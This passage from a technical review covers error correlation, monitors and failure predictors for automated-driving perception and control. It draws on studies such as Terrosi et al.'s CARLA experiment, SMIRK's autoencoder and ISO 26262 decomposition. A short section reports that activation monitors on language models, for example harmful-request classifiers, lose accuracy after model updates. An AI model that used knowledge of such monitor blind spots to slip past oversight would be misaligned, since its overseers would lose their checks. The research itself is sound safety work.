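The error correlation was about 0.24, far lower than for networks that read identical images. The five networks' combined answer was right 89% of the time, compared with 70% to 82% for the individual networks. This gain was much larger than on the letters, where five networks were barely better than one. The decorrelating penalty gave no further improvement.

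The errors were still not independent. All five networks failed together on about 3% of the digits. Their average accuracy was 75%, so if their errors had been independent, this would have happened on only about 0.1%. Some digits were presumably so badly written that they were hard to read from every angle. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that the lowest correlation in their experiments would reduce the required test data by at most a factor of ten.

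Five views of a digit are a poor substitute for a camera, a lidar and a radar. The views come from one point cloud, so any defect in it affects all five, whereas physical sensors measure different things. But real sensors on one car also pass through the same fog, and the toy experiment has nothing comparable. Gottschalk and colleagues say their findings do not carry over directly to physically different sensors or to harder tasks such as object detection.

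Conventional software shows a similar benefit from different inputs. Littlewood and colleagues mention Tandem computers, which ran identical copies of a program on two loosely connected machines. The arrangement survived 82% of software failures because many faults appear only in a particular state that didn't arise on both machines at once. Ammann and Knight reran Knight and Leveson's programs on slightly altered versions of the inputs that had caused failures. The chance of failing again ranged from 0 to 99% depending on the fault, so a second, slightly different view helps much more with some errors than with others.

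### Why a low correlation is expensive to prove

Gottschalk and colleagues' most discouraging result doesn't depend on any experiment. Suppose that two networks are independent and that each fails on a fraction *p* of frames, where *p* is one in a thousand. To show that they fail together on only about one frame in a million, an engineer must show that the correlation *r* between their failures is no larger than about 0.001. The joint failure rate is approximately *p*² + *rp*, and with a larger *r* the second term would exceed the first.

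Proving that two networks make independent errors takes no less data than testing them as a single system. A correlation estimated from *N* frames has a 95% margin of error of about 1.96 / √*N*, so reducing the margin to 0.001 takes about 3.8 million labelled frames. Testing the pair as a single system takes about 3 million frames without a joint failure to show with 95% confidence that their joint failure rate is below one in a million.

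A low correlation is hard to measure because most of the evidence comes from frames on which both networks fail, and a good design makes these frames rare. In 100,000 labelled frames, the expected number of joint failures is about 60 at a correlation of 0.6, one at 0.01 and 0.1 at zero. The first case is easy to recognise, but the other two are almost indistinguishable, since a pair with a correlation of 0.01 would show no joint failures about a third of the time. A small test can therefore show that errors are not independent, but it takes a very large test to support the claim that they are.

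In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli had reached much the same conclusion for ordinary software at NASA. They argue that experiments can't justify assuming independent failures in systems that must almost never fail, and that the other arguments for independence are too subjective to replace experiments.

Weaker claims need much less data. To show with 95% confidence that a second network repeats no more than 10% of the component's failures, an engineer needs about 30 component failures, none of which the second network repeats. At one failure per thousand frames, that takes around 30,000 labelled frames. This supports a detection rate of 90%, which would be very good for a failure predictor, but it doesn't establish the one-in-a-million rate of joint failure that multiplying the two networks' failure rates would give.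 The result holds only for the conditions tested.

### Training methods that differ more

The Wuppertal networks were small and closely related. Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, compared 82 much larger models, which they trained or collected, on ImageNet. Their starting point was ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and they paired it with models that differed from it in five increasingly drastic ways:

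- only the random starting weights;
- training settings, such as the learning rate;
- the architecture;
- the training objective, for example learning to group altered copies of the same image instead of learning from class labels;
- the training data, often hundreds of millions of images from other sources.

For each pair of models, the study counted the images that exactly one of the two classified correctly. This number rose as the models' training differed more. To keep differences in accuracy from explaining the result, the study mainly compared models that were right on 74% to 78% of images. This avoids the problem in the Wuppertal experiment, where training on separate data also made the networks worse.

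Averaging the predictions of two very different models, ResNet-50 and ALIGN, raised accuracy to 83.4%. Alone, ResNet-50 was right on 76.5% of images, and ALIGN, which learned from captioned images as CLIP did, was right on 75.5%. If their errors had been independent, at least one of the two would have been right on about 94% of images. The gap between 83.4% and 94% doesn't measure the correlation, because the averaged prediction can't always follow the model that is right, but the result gives no reason to think that the errors were close to independent. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues call the errors "increasingly uncorrelated", which means that the correlation fell, but not necessarily to zero.

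The results also match Littlewood and Miller's idea of two difficulty functions. CLIP did better on man-made objects and ResNet-50 on nature. Each model tended to be more confident on the images that only it classified correctly, which is why averaging their predictions worked well. Models with different architectures were more specialised than models that differed only in their starting weights, though they did not specialise in particular classes of object.

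It is hard to say which difference matters most. Models in the last group usually differed in both training objective and data, and Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues note that the pairs whose errors differed most also tended to differ in both. A developer who gives a monitor its own data but trains it the same way as the component can't expect the same benefit. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues cite earlier work in which a combination of networks trained on different subsets of one dataset did no better than a single network trained on all of it. That agrees with the Wuppertal experiment, in which the share of joint errors did not change.

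A less accurate model can still be useful if it is different enough. Adding a version of CLIP with 63.3% accuracy to ResNet-50 raised accuracy from 76.2% to 77.7%. But such a model would make a poor disagreement monitor, because it would be wrong on more than a third of images and most of its disagreements with an accurate component would be false alarms.

### From two classifiers to a component and its monitor

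These experiments counted images on which both networks were wrong, but a disagreement monitor misses a failure only when the two networks are wrong *in the same way*. The probability of a missed failure is therefore

P(missed failure) = P(both fail) × P(same wrong answer given that both fail)

The correlation formula gives the first factor, which is an upper limit on missed failures. The true rate is far below this limit when a task has many possible wrong answers, as with the 345 classes of sketches. Depth estimates can differ in even more ways, which may be why disagreement among three copies of GA-Net revealed most of its failures in the simulated city.

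When two detectors both miss a pedestrian, their answers agree, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error. The rate of undetected misses is therefore the rate at which both detectors miss. If each misses one pedestrian in a thousand and their errors have a correlation of 0.6, about 600 pedestrians in a million go undetected, compared with 1,000 for a single detector. Two detectors that both report an object that isn't there are less likely to agree, because they would have to place it in the same position. A monitor that flags disagreement is therefore probably best at catching false objects and wrong distances, and worst at catching missed pedestrians, which are the most serious errors.

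The value of a disagreement also depends on what the machine can do after an alarm. Eckhardt and Lee counted every joint failure as a failure of the whole system, even if the outputs differed, because they assumed that the system had no safe state. Swedish trains could stop at a red signal, and the A310 could land safely without the disconnected system. A car in slow traffic can brake, but on a motorway it may be much harder to act on an alarm that shows only that one of two networks is wrong.

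Less correlated errors also mean more false alarms, even if the monitoring network is no less accurate. If each network fails on one frame in a thousand and their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the monitoring network is wrong while the component is right on about 400 frames in a million, and these are false alarms. At a correlation of zero, the number rises to about 1,000.

A failure predictor doesn't repeat the component's task, so the correlations measured here don't apply to it. Littlewood and Miller's formula can still describe it, with one change. Let *d*(*x*) be the chance that the component fails on frame *x*, and let *s*(*x*) be the chance that the predictor stays silent. If the two are independent once the frame is fixed, then

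P(missed failure) = mean of *d* × mean of *s* + Cov(*d*, *s*)

Here the covariance should be strongly negative, because a good predictor raises an alarm on hard frames and not on easy ones. In the made-up example below, the component fails on about 50 of 10,000 frames.

| Frames | Share of all frames | Component fails | Predictor stays silent | Missed failures per 10,000 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
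| Ordinary | 98% | 0.1% | 95% | 9.3 |
| Glare | 1.5% | 20% | 10% | 3.0 |
| Unfamiliar object | 0.5% | 20% | 95% | 9.5 |

The predictor catches 28 of the 50 failures. It would catch about three if its warnings were unrelated to difficulty. It does well in glare because it has learned that glare causes errors. Unfamiliar objects cause a fifth of the component's failures but more than two fifths of those the predictor misses. On those frames, both the component and the predictor fail because neither was trained on such objects.

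## A safety monitor watching a controller that keeps learning

In most of the experiments so far, the monitored component stayed the same while researchers measured how well its monitor worked. Real driving software changes often because developers keep retraining it on data from their fleets. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested what happens to a monitor when the system it checks improves. Their monitor was more independent than most of the designs described so far because it was conventional software rather than a trained network and had its own sensor.

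The experiment tests whether a manufacturer can measure the share of hazards that the monitor fails to stop just once, then reuse that figure after each controller update. Terrosi and colleagues call this solution "illusory". A car's accident rate is that share multiplied by the rate at which its controller causes hazards. If the share never changed, the manufacturer would only have to count how often each new controller causes hazards, which takes much less driving than counting accidents.

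### Replaying each crash with the monitor on

The car drove in CARLA, an open-source simulator of city traffic. A single network turned sensor data directly into driving commands and was trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward. The monitor used a simulated lidar, which the controller did not use. It compared two consecutive scans to track objects and estimate the relative speed of those ahead, then braked if the car was getting too close to stop in time.

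1. The researchers saved the network at five stages of training, which gave them controllers 1 to 5.
2. Each controller drove the same 2,400 trips without the monitor, until it crashed or reached its destination. The trips combined 150 routes, four traffic levels and four random seeds. The lightest traffic had 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles, and the other levels doubled the pedestrians, the vehicles or both.
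3. The simulator replayed each trip, repeating the controller's recorded actions with the monitor running. The monitor's alerts had no effect until two seconds before the recorded crash.
4. During those two seconds, an alert triggered emergency braking. If the car avoided the crash, the monitor had succeeded.

At its top speed of 50 km/h, the car travels about 28 metres in two seconds. The researchers disabled the brakes until then because an early false alarm could have slowed the car enough for it never to meet the hazard. The detection rate in this experiment is therefore the share of the controller's crashes that the monitor prevented, and an alert that came too late to stop the car counts as a miss.

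### A safer controller in a less safe car

The table gives the results for the lightest traffic.

| Controller | Crashes per km without monitor | Detection rate | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 76% | 0.228 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 69% | 0.205 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 72% | 0.151 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |

The monitor made every controller safer, but it helped the last one, controller 5, least. Without the monitor, controller 5 crashed 42% less often than controller 2, but when both were monitored, it crashed slightly more often. The monitor prevented 57% of controller 5's crashes, and it would have had to prevent at least 59% to make controller 5 safer than the monitored controller 2.

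At every traffic level, controller 5 drove better than controller 2, but the car with the monitor was less safe with controller 5.

| Traffic | Without monitor, controller 2 → 5 | Detection rate | With monitor, controller 2 → 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightest | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
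| Twice both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

An engineer who measured the detection rate with controller 2 and reused it for controller 5 would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre, averaged over the four levels. The actual figure was 0.174, so the prediction would have been 39% too low.

The fall in the detection rate is much better established than the rise in accidents. Terrosi and colleagues give no confidence intervals, but each traffic level had 600 trips, and each trip could end in at most one crash. In the lightest traffic, the comparison therefore uses at most 144 unprevented crashes for controller 2 and 258 for controller 5. A 4% difference between rates from counts this small could easily be chance. The average rise over all four levels is 13%, which is probably real, though the evidence for it is not strong.

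Controllers 3 and 4, which came between controllers 2 and 5, were worse than both. The car was safer at every level with controller 5 than with controller 4, so a developer who compared each version only with the previous one would have seen an improvement and might not have noticed that an older version, with the same monitor, had been safer.

The controllers were also very immature. Even the best one crashed about once every 3.4 km without the monitor, and all five came from the same training process, so another training run might show a different pattern. Terrosi and colleagues say the experiment doesn't show how common such reversals are in real cars, only that a safety argument can't rest on the assumption that they don't happen.

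The monitor raised false alarms on 0.4% to 1% of simulation steps. At ten steps per second, a rate of 0.5% means one false alarm every 20 seconds on average. These could do no harm in the experiment, because the brakes worked only in the last two seconds before a crash, but sudden braking on a real road can cause a rear-end collision. A better controller might cause more false alarms, for example by learning bold manoeuvres that it would complete safely but that set off the monitor.

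### How training changes the mix of hazards

Training the controller tends to remove the hazards that the monitor handles well and leave those it handles badly. For example, a monitor might always stop the car behind a slower vehicle but never react in time to someone stepping out from the side.

| | Before training | After training, no new hazards | After training, some new hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
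| Hazards the monitor can stop | 90 | 15 | 15 |
| Hazards it can't stop | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 25 | 30 |
| Detection rate | 90% | 60% | 50% |
| Accidents | 10 | 10 | 15 |

Before training, the controller causes 100 hazards, and the monitor's 90% detection rate leaves 10 accidents. The controller then learns to keep its distance from slower vehicles, which removes 75 hazards. The detection rate drops to 60%, so there are still 10 accidents. In the last column, training has also introduced five hazards that the monitor can't stop. The controller now causes only 30 hazards, but the detection rate is 50%, so there are 15 accidents instead of the three that a 90% rate would leave.

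Removing hazards can therefore lower the detection rate, but the car can become less safe only if the new controller also causes hazards that the old one didn't. Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, made the same point about ordinary programs with error checkers. An improvement is certain to help only if the new version fails on no input that the old one handled correctly. For example, while fixing a bug that the checker always caught, a programmer might introduce one that it can't catch.

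Both effects seem to occur in the simulation. With twice as many vehicles, controller 2 caused 69 crashes per 100 km, of which the monitor prevented about 52. Controller 5 caused 51, of which the monitor prevented about 31. Controller 5 therefore caused 18 fewer crashes, but the number the monitor failed to prevent rose from about 17 to 20.

Terrosi and colleagues don't classify the crashes, so the cause of the extra ones is unknown. The extra crashes may happen because a controller that goes longer without crashing gets further along its route and meets junctions that earlier versions never reached.

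### A detection rate belongs to a pair of systems

Popov and Strigini argue that a checker's detection rate can't even be defined without specifying what it checks. In simplified form, their formula is

detection rate = 1 − Σ *Q*(*x*) *d*(*x*) *m*(*x*) / Σ *Q*(*x*) *d*(*x*)

where *Q*(*x*) is how often input *x* occurs, *d*(*x*) is again the component's chance of failing on it, and *m*(*x*) is the probability that the monitor misses that failure. Retraining the component changes *d*(*x*), which appears in both sums. It can also change *m*(*x*) even if the monitor stays the same, because the component may now fail in a different way on the same input. In principle, the new detection rate could be anything from 0 to 100%.

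The monitor's detection rate stays the same if, on every input, training makes failures rarer by the same factor and the monitor misses the same share of them as before, because the factor cancels. Something like this may have happened between controllers 1 and 2, when the crash rate nearly halved in the lightest traffic and the detection rate stayed at 76%. Popov and Strigini give a physical example, in which engineers test a computer's defences against cosmic rays by exposing it to stronger radiation of the same kind. Faults become more frequent, but their mix should stay the same, so the detection rate should carry over.

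The formula also shows why engineers can't calculate a monitor's detection rate by weighting each driving condition by how common it is. Suppose 90% of driving is by day, when the monitor catches 95% of failures, and 10% is at night, when it catches 50%. Weighting by driving time gives a detection rate of about 90%. But if 80% of failures happen at night, the monitor catches only 59% of all failures. The correct weight for each condition is its share of the component's failures, and these shares change with every new version.

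The dependence would disappear if the monitor never missed anything, because its detection rate would then be 100% with any controller. Littlewood and Rushby's *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (2012) considers systems in which one of two channels is so simple, and so thoroughly analysed, that engineers can plausibly claim it is perfect. The lidar monitor missed about a quarter of the crashes even at its best, so engineers could not plausibly make that claim about it. They could hardly make it about a trained failure predictor either.

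For other monitors, Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers have to test the controller and monitor together after every change to the learned part. This takes much more work than testing each separately.

### Retraining the perception network under a failure predictor

The experiment included neither a separate perception network nor a trained failure predictor, so applying its result to them is an inference. A failure predictor seems more vulnerable than the lidar monitor to changes in the component it monitors, because its training labels record where one version of that component failed. If the old version often failed in glare and the new one handles glare well, the predictor will still raise alarms in glare, and most of them will be false. It may also miss failures that the new version introduces.

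Developers could make this worse by retraining the component on frames that set off the failure predictor, which would remove the failures the predictor can detect and leave the others. Terrosi and colleagues raise the similar possibility that using the monitor's alerts to train the controller would reduce the detection rate further, but they didn't test it.

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether a failure predictor still works after the perception network it monitors is retrained. The nearest evidence comes from moving a monitor to a different detector. *TaskGuard* (2026) presents a score that predicts how much an object detector will benefit from cleaning up a noisy image. The score had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the actual benefit for YOLO11s, the detector it was built on, but only 0.30 for another detector, RT-DETR-L. Using the score to decide when to clean up images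 for RT-DETR-L still reduced the share of images on which the clean-up did harm from 28.5% to 19.8%. This evidence is indirect because switching detectors is a bigger change than retraining one, and the score doesn't predict failures as such.

Language models provide a more direct test. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained small classifiers on the activations of two language models, for example to recognise harmful requests, then updated the models and left the classifiers unchanged. When a model's weights were stored at lower precision, only 2% of the classifiers lost 0.05 or more of AUROC. After additional training, between 43% and 54% did, depending on the method, and about one in seven ended with an AUROC below 0.70.

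Detection could get worse by more than the AUROC indicates. Over all the updates, the classifiers of harmful requests lost a median of only 0.024 in AUROC, but their median detection rate at a 1% false alarm rate fell by ten percentage points.

To repair these classifiers, Duan ran the same unlabelled inputs through the old and new models and fitted a map from the new activations to the old ones. All 111 classifiers that needed repair regained at least half of their lost AUROC. The repair works because a harmful request is still harmful after the update. It would probably help a failure predictor less. Even if the map restored the meaning of the activations, the predictor would still predict the old version's failures, and correcting that would take new failure labels.

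Some evidence points the other way. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) searched for rare failures of fully trained agents in simulation, including a racing car that could hit a wall and a humanoid that could fall over. They trained a failure predictor on earlier, weaker versions of each agent, which failed more often, and used it to choose test situations for the final version. The predictor found a failure of the car after a median of 5 attempts, compared with 1,000 for random testing. It found a failure of the humanoid after 33 attempts, compared with 110,000.

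Those predictors remained useful after much more training. However, finding one failure quickly is easier than catching most of them, and Uesato and colleagues report no detection rate. They did use the car's predictor to estimate the car's overall failure rate, and needed 750 test drives instead of 11,000 to get within a factor of three. That would have been hard if the predictor had missed a whole class of common failures.

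The method explicitly assumes that the weaker versions fail in ways related to the final one's failures. Replaying the situations that had caused failures during training sometimes found none, because the agent had learned to handle those cases while still failing in others. A predictor that has learned what makes a situation difficult should therefore remain more accurate after the agent is retrained than one that has memorised where the old version failed.

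Developers could also limit the damage when they retrain the component. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, studied people who had learned when to distrust an AI system. They found that an update could make the system more accurate and still hurt the team's performance, because it introduced errors that the users didn't expect, and they proposed a training objective that penalises new errors. The same penalty might protect a failure predictor, since a better component can make the whole system less safe only by making new errors. The penalty would not stop the detection rate from falling as the easily detected failures disappear.

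The alternative is to keep training the monitor too. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, describes a failure monitor that keeps learning from a robot's work with people. Such a monitor can adapt to a new version of the controller only after that version has produced some failures, so the period just after an update remains the riskiest.

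## Independence in automotive standards and vehicle architectures

Carmakers have to argue that a car is safe before they sell it, and independence is a formal part of that argument. The main standard, ISO 26262, covers hazards caused by malfunctions in a vehicle's electronics or software. It lets engineers develop two parts of a car less strictly than they would have to develop one part alone, if the two are sufficiently independent. Developers therefore have a good reason to pair a neural network with a monitor and call the two independent.

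### Splitting a strict requirement

Engineers start by listing hazards, such as failing to brake for a pedestrian, and rate each one's severity from 1 to 3, exposure from 1 to 4 and controllability from 1 to 3. Exposure is how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters, and a controllability rating of 3 means that people can hardly prevent the harm. The ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, from A to D, and D requires the most rigorous development and testing. In the rating table in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020), ratings that add up to 10 give level D, and totals of 9, 8 and 7 give C, B and A. Hazards with lower totals need no ASIL.

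A component normally inherits the strictest Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) of the requirements it serves. According to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018), engineers can lower that level through *ASIL decomposition*, which splits a requirement between two elements. Each element must be able to satisfy the requirement without the other, and the two must be sufficiently independent. A level D requirement can then become two level B requirements, and a level C requirement can become one level B requirement and one level A requirement. Engineers can make the split at any stage, from the early safety concept to the software, as *A Method towards the Systematic Architecting of Functionally Safe Automated Driving* (2019) explains.

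According to *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020), splitting a safety requirement across redundant components is the only known way to lower a learned component's integrity level once the hazard analysis has set it. The paper proposes giving each redundant component its own model, training data and development team. This applies N-version programming to neural networks, but in the Wuppertal experiments the classifiers' errors stayed correlated even when their data and architecture differed. According to a table in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), ISO 26262 also highly recommends independent parallel redundancy at level D, which engineers can achieve with dissimilar software in each path.

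### What an analysis of dependent failures must show

Engineers support a claim of independence with an analysis of dependent failures, which part 9 of ISO 26262 covers. They look for common causes of failure, such as the loss of a shared power supply, and for cascading failures, in which one element causes another to fail, as when a faulty program overwrites memory that its monitor uses. They must show that no plausible failure of either kind would violate the safety requirement, or add a measure to prevent it, such as a second power supply.

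This works well for hardware, because engineers can trace the cables to find what two control units share and then duplicate any shared part. It also suits coded faults fairly well, because a fault sits in particular lines of code and correcting those lines removes it. The fit is imperfect even for code, however, because programs can fail together without sharing any part. Several of Knight and Leveson's students made the same mistake about the precision of cosines without sharing any code, and no diagram of their programs would have revealed the link.

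The idea of independence in automotive standards fits hardware faults better than it fits the errors of learned models. Two networks can run on separate computers with separate power supplies and still both miss a cyclist in the dark, because dark images are hard for both. The images cause this link, so engineers can't find it by inspecting the design. They have to count how often both networks fail on the same labelled data.

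Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe the framework behind BMW's first car that lets drivers take their eyes off the road. They see a mismatch between ISO 26262, which expects developers to resolve every error they identify, and perception systems, which always have some errors left. For example, if a car must detect every pedestrian within 50 m and locate each one to within 1 m longitudinally, long enough testing will turn up violations however much the developers improve the system.

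According to *Safety design concepts*, ISO 26262 treats three or more independent hardware faults as safe, so they need no countermeasures. This is reasonable for unrelated hardware faults, but it would be a mistake to apply the same rule to simultaneous errors by several networks, since five separately trained letter classifiers were all wrong on about 4% of images.

*Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (2026) mentions earlier work in which a car verifies the independence and diversity of its redundant subsystems while it is running, so that developers can add new components to an existing vehicle. Such a check could presumably confirm that two subsystems use different sensors, but it couldn't confirm that their errors are unrelated, because the car has no correct answers to compare their outputs with.

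### Hazards without a fault

A detector can miss a pedestrian in low sun even when nothing is wrong with its hardware or code. ISO 26262 assumes that a system's specified behaviour is safe and covers only deviations from it. Werling and colleagues give the example of a specification that doesn't require the car to adapt its speed to potholes. In that case, engineers working only to ISO 26262 will not assess how the car handles a bad road.

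ISO 21448 (2022), "safety of the intended functionality", covers this gap by addressing "functional insufficiencies", which are shortcomings in the perception or decisions of a car that is working as built. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) summarises the process. Engineers identify conditions that could trigger hazardous behaviour and test the system in them. They then look for hazardous scenarios that nobody had thought of and estimate how likely the car is to meet more of these. If the remaining risk is too high, they change the design and repeat the process. Glare that makes both a detector and its monitor fail belongs in this analysis even though neither has a fault.

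For cars that drive without constant supervision, ISO 21448 suggests starting from an acceptable risk for the whole vehicle and deriving performance targets for its components. Werling and colleagues find the standard vague on how to do this. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to machine learning, with less focus on the implementation and more on the data and tools. But it assumes that engineers have already derived an acceptable error rate for the learned component. Independence matters most in that derivation, because a network's acceptable error rate depends on how many of its errors the monitor catches.

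### Three sensors and an assumption

Werling and colleagues show how much test driving an assumption of independence can save. In their example, a camera, a lidar and a radar each look for pedestrians, and the car brakes if at least two of them detect one. In 1,000 encounters, the three sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. To allow for the small sample, the estimated probability of a miss is (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2) for *k* misses in *n* encounters, which gives 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If the misses are independent, the car fails to brake with probability

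*p* = *p*₁*p*₂ + *p*₁*p*₃ + *p*₂*p*₃ − 2*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃

or about 1.1 in 100,000. Testing the complete system as a single unit would take about 100,000 successful stops to support the same estimate, a hundred times as many.

Independence is assumed for a first analysis, on the grounds that the three sensors work on different physical principles. By the correlated-error formula, a correlation of 0.01 between each pair of sensors would make the car fail to brake about three to six times as often as it would if their errors were independent, depending on how often all three miss together. The 1,000 encounters are too few to detect this increase, because even at the higher rate the expected number of failures to brake is below 0.1. The figures are illustrative, and BMW's framework includes an analysis of dependent performance as a separate validation step.

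### SMIRK and its autoencoder

Borg and colleagues built SMIRK, a pedestrian braking system, in a driving simulator. They published it with a complete *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that its learned component is safe enough. They limited it to easy conditions: a country road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

1. A radar detects an object ahead, and the software calculates the time to a collision.
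2. If this is under four seconds, a YOLOv5 detector looks for a pedestrian in the camera image.
3. If the detector reports one, an autoencoder checks whether the part of the image around the detection is familiar.
4. Hand-written rules exclude impossible cases, such as a flying pedestrian. If the detection passes, the car brakes.

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image, here to 1,024 numbers, and then rebuilds it. The rebuilt image is fairly accurate when the original resembles the training images, so a large difference between the two suggests an unfamiliar input. SMIRK discards the detection if the mean squared difference exceeds 0.004.

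Borg and colleagues trained the detector and the autoencoder that monitors it on the same images, about 80% of their development data. The images showed three simulated people (a man in casual clothes, a woman in business casual and a man in business clothes) and a few cylinders. They tested both models on other people and other shapes. Engineers who had not helped develop the model led the final verification, so the testing was done by independent people, even though the monitor shared its training data with the detector.

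The autoencoder can't catch missed pedestrians, because SMIRK runs it only after the detector has detected a pedestrian. It is meant to prevent "ghost braking" for objects that aren't people. Borg and colleagues reasoned that a driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system has missed but can do nothing about a sudden, unnecessary stop.

The table shows the results for objects within 80 m. The internal test had about 106,000 images and the final verification about 158,000.

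| | Internal test: detector alone | Internal test: with autoencoder | Verification: detector alone | Verification: with autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False detections | 444 | 13 | 330 | 23 |
| Missed pedestrians | 173 | 193 | 210 | 2,972 |

In the internal test, the autoencoder removed 431 false detections and only 20 correct ones. In the verification, it removed 307 false detections and 2,762 correct ones. SMIRK still met all its performance requirements. For example, the share of pedestrians missed within 50 m rose from 0.18% to 3.2%, below the 7% limit. Without the autoencoder, SMIRK would have failed the requirement on false detections.

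Of the 2,762 additional misses, 2,546 involved the only man in the verification images, a construction worker, while 203 involved the child and 13 the woman. The detector recognised the construction worker reliably, but the autoencoder rejected about 4% of those detections, probably because he looked unlike the men it had trained on. Borg and colleagues' log of known errors includes distant children and partly hidden pedestrians but not the construction worker, although road workers are among the people a car is most likely to meet in its lane.

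The autoencoder shared training data with the detector but rejected every cone, sphere and pyramid that the detector had mistaken for a person. However, three people are too few to define what a familiar person looks like, and when the autoencoder wrongly rejects a real person, SMIRK misses a pedestrian that the detector had found. SMIRK never reconsiders a rejected object, so a single rejected frame before braking begins can prevent braking for the rest of the encounter.

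In 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians, SMIRK braked every time and avoided 23 collisions. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 to 20 m from the car. SMIRK never braked for shapes. These tests are encouraging, but 25 encounters are too few to reveal a problem that affects 4% of one person's images.

### Whether rejecting unfamiliar inputs catches errors

A better autoencoder might accept the construction worker and still reject cones. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) measured how many of a classifier's errors even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would catch. Their test sets mixed ordinary images with unfamiliar ones. They knew which images were unfamiliar, so they simulated a perfect detector by flagging exactly those, then counted the classifier's errors among them.

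The experiments used three datasets of small images, two network architectures and, for each dataset, nine kinds of unfamiliar input, making 54 combinations. Three kinds were pictures of objects from classes the network wasn't trained on. Three were images altered by changes in brightness, blur or pixelation, and three were adversarial, meaning images changed slightly to make the network fail.

Unknown objects should be the easiest case, because the network always misclassifies them. Even there, the perfect detector caught a median of less than 93% of the errors, and those it missed were ordinary images that the network got wrong. When the images were altered or adversarial, the detector missed a larger share of the errors and flagged many images that the network had classified correctly. One network was still right on more than 80% of images after a moderate change in brightness, so if the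 detector flagged all of them, more than 80% of its alarms would be false.

The 93% figure is probably too high for road driving, because unfamiliar images made up a large part of these test sets. Suppose a network is wrong on 5% of familiar images and on every unfamiliar one. In a test with 10,000 images of each kind, a perfect detector of unfamiliar images catches 10,000 of 10,500 errors, or 95%. If only 100 of 10,000 images are unfamiliar, it catches 100 of 595 errors, or 17%.

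Guérin and colleagues compared six real monitors and found that the best at spotting unfamiliar images weren't always the best at catching errors, which Ferreira and colleagues also note. Guérin and colleagues suggest slightly improving monitors that learn what is normal from the component's training images by leaving out the images the component got wrong. For one monitor, this raised the average detection rate from 75% to 77%, while the share of its alarms that were correct stayed at 68%. They tested only image classifiers, so the exact figures won't apply to driving, but any perception network makes some errors on familiar scenes.

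### Comparing perception models in a car park

A disagreement monitor can catch some errors in familiar scenes. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) combines one with an anomaly monitor in an architecture developed at Clausthal University of Technology.

In this design, several neural networks with different sensors each produce a list of objects. A "function monitor" compares the lists within a zone around the car that grows with its speed and bends with its steering. Disagreements about distant objects therefore don't trigger it. If the lists differ by more than the limits set in the hazard analysis, the monitor excludes the outvoted network or stops the car. An "anomaly monitor" checks whether the scene resembles the training data. If it doesn't, the car is supposed to switch to a fallback that uses no machine learning. The fallback groups lidar points into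 clusters and fits simple shapes to them, such as rectangles for vehicles and cylinders for pedestrians.

Aslam and colleagues tested the monitors on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park, in two staged scenarios. In the first, they attached a poster of a car to a box. The camera network reported a truck and the lidar network reported no vehicle, so the function monitor detected a disagreement and triggered an emergency stop. In the second, a person lay on the ground in front of the car, and the anomaly monitor raised an alarm because the training data contained nobody in that position. After the researchers retrained the system with the recorded scene, the monitor raised no alarm the next time.

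Aslam and colleagues evaluated the system only qualitatively. They report no detection rate, false alarm rate or count of errors the networks made together, and they say they have not yet validated the switch to the fallback. The group had tested an earlier version of the function monitor on a model car, also only qualitatively, in *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues, 2024).

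The poster test is a good case for the design, because a flat picture can fool a camera but a lidar measures its shape. It also shows two limits. With only two networks there is no majority, so the car can detect that one is wrong but not which one, and it can only stop. Like other disagreement monitors, this one also can't detect a pedestrian whom both networks miss. The design requires most of the networks to confirm each *perceived* object, so an object that none of them perceives is never checked.

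The second scenario shows a risk of retraining. The anomaly monitor stops flagging a scene once it counts as familiar, whether or not the detector has learned to handle it. If the detector still missed some people lying in the road after retraining, the monitor would no longer warn about them. The fallback would also need testing in this scenario, because a cylinder fits a standing person better than a person lying down.

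### Rules that engineers write

Instead of training a monitor, engineers can write down what correct behaviour looks like and check it automatically. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, present a method called FAME for doing this. A safety engineer states a requirement in signal temporal logic, a formal language for describing how measurements may change over time. For example, the rule

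G((*distance* < 30 ∧ *pedestrian*) ⇒ F₍₀,₀.₁₎(*confidence* > 0.8))

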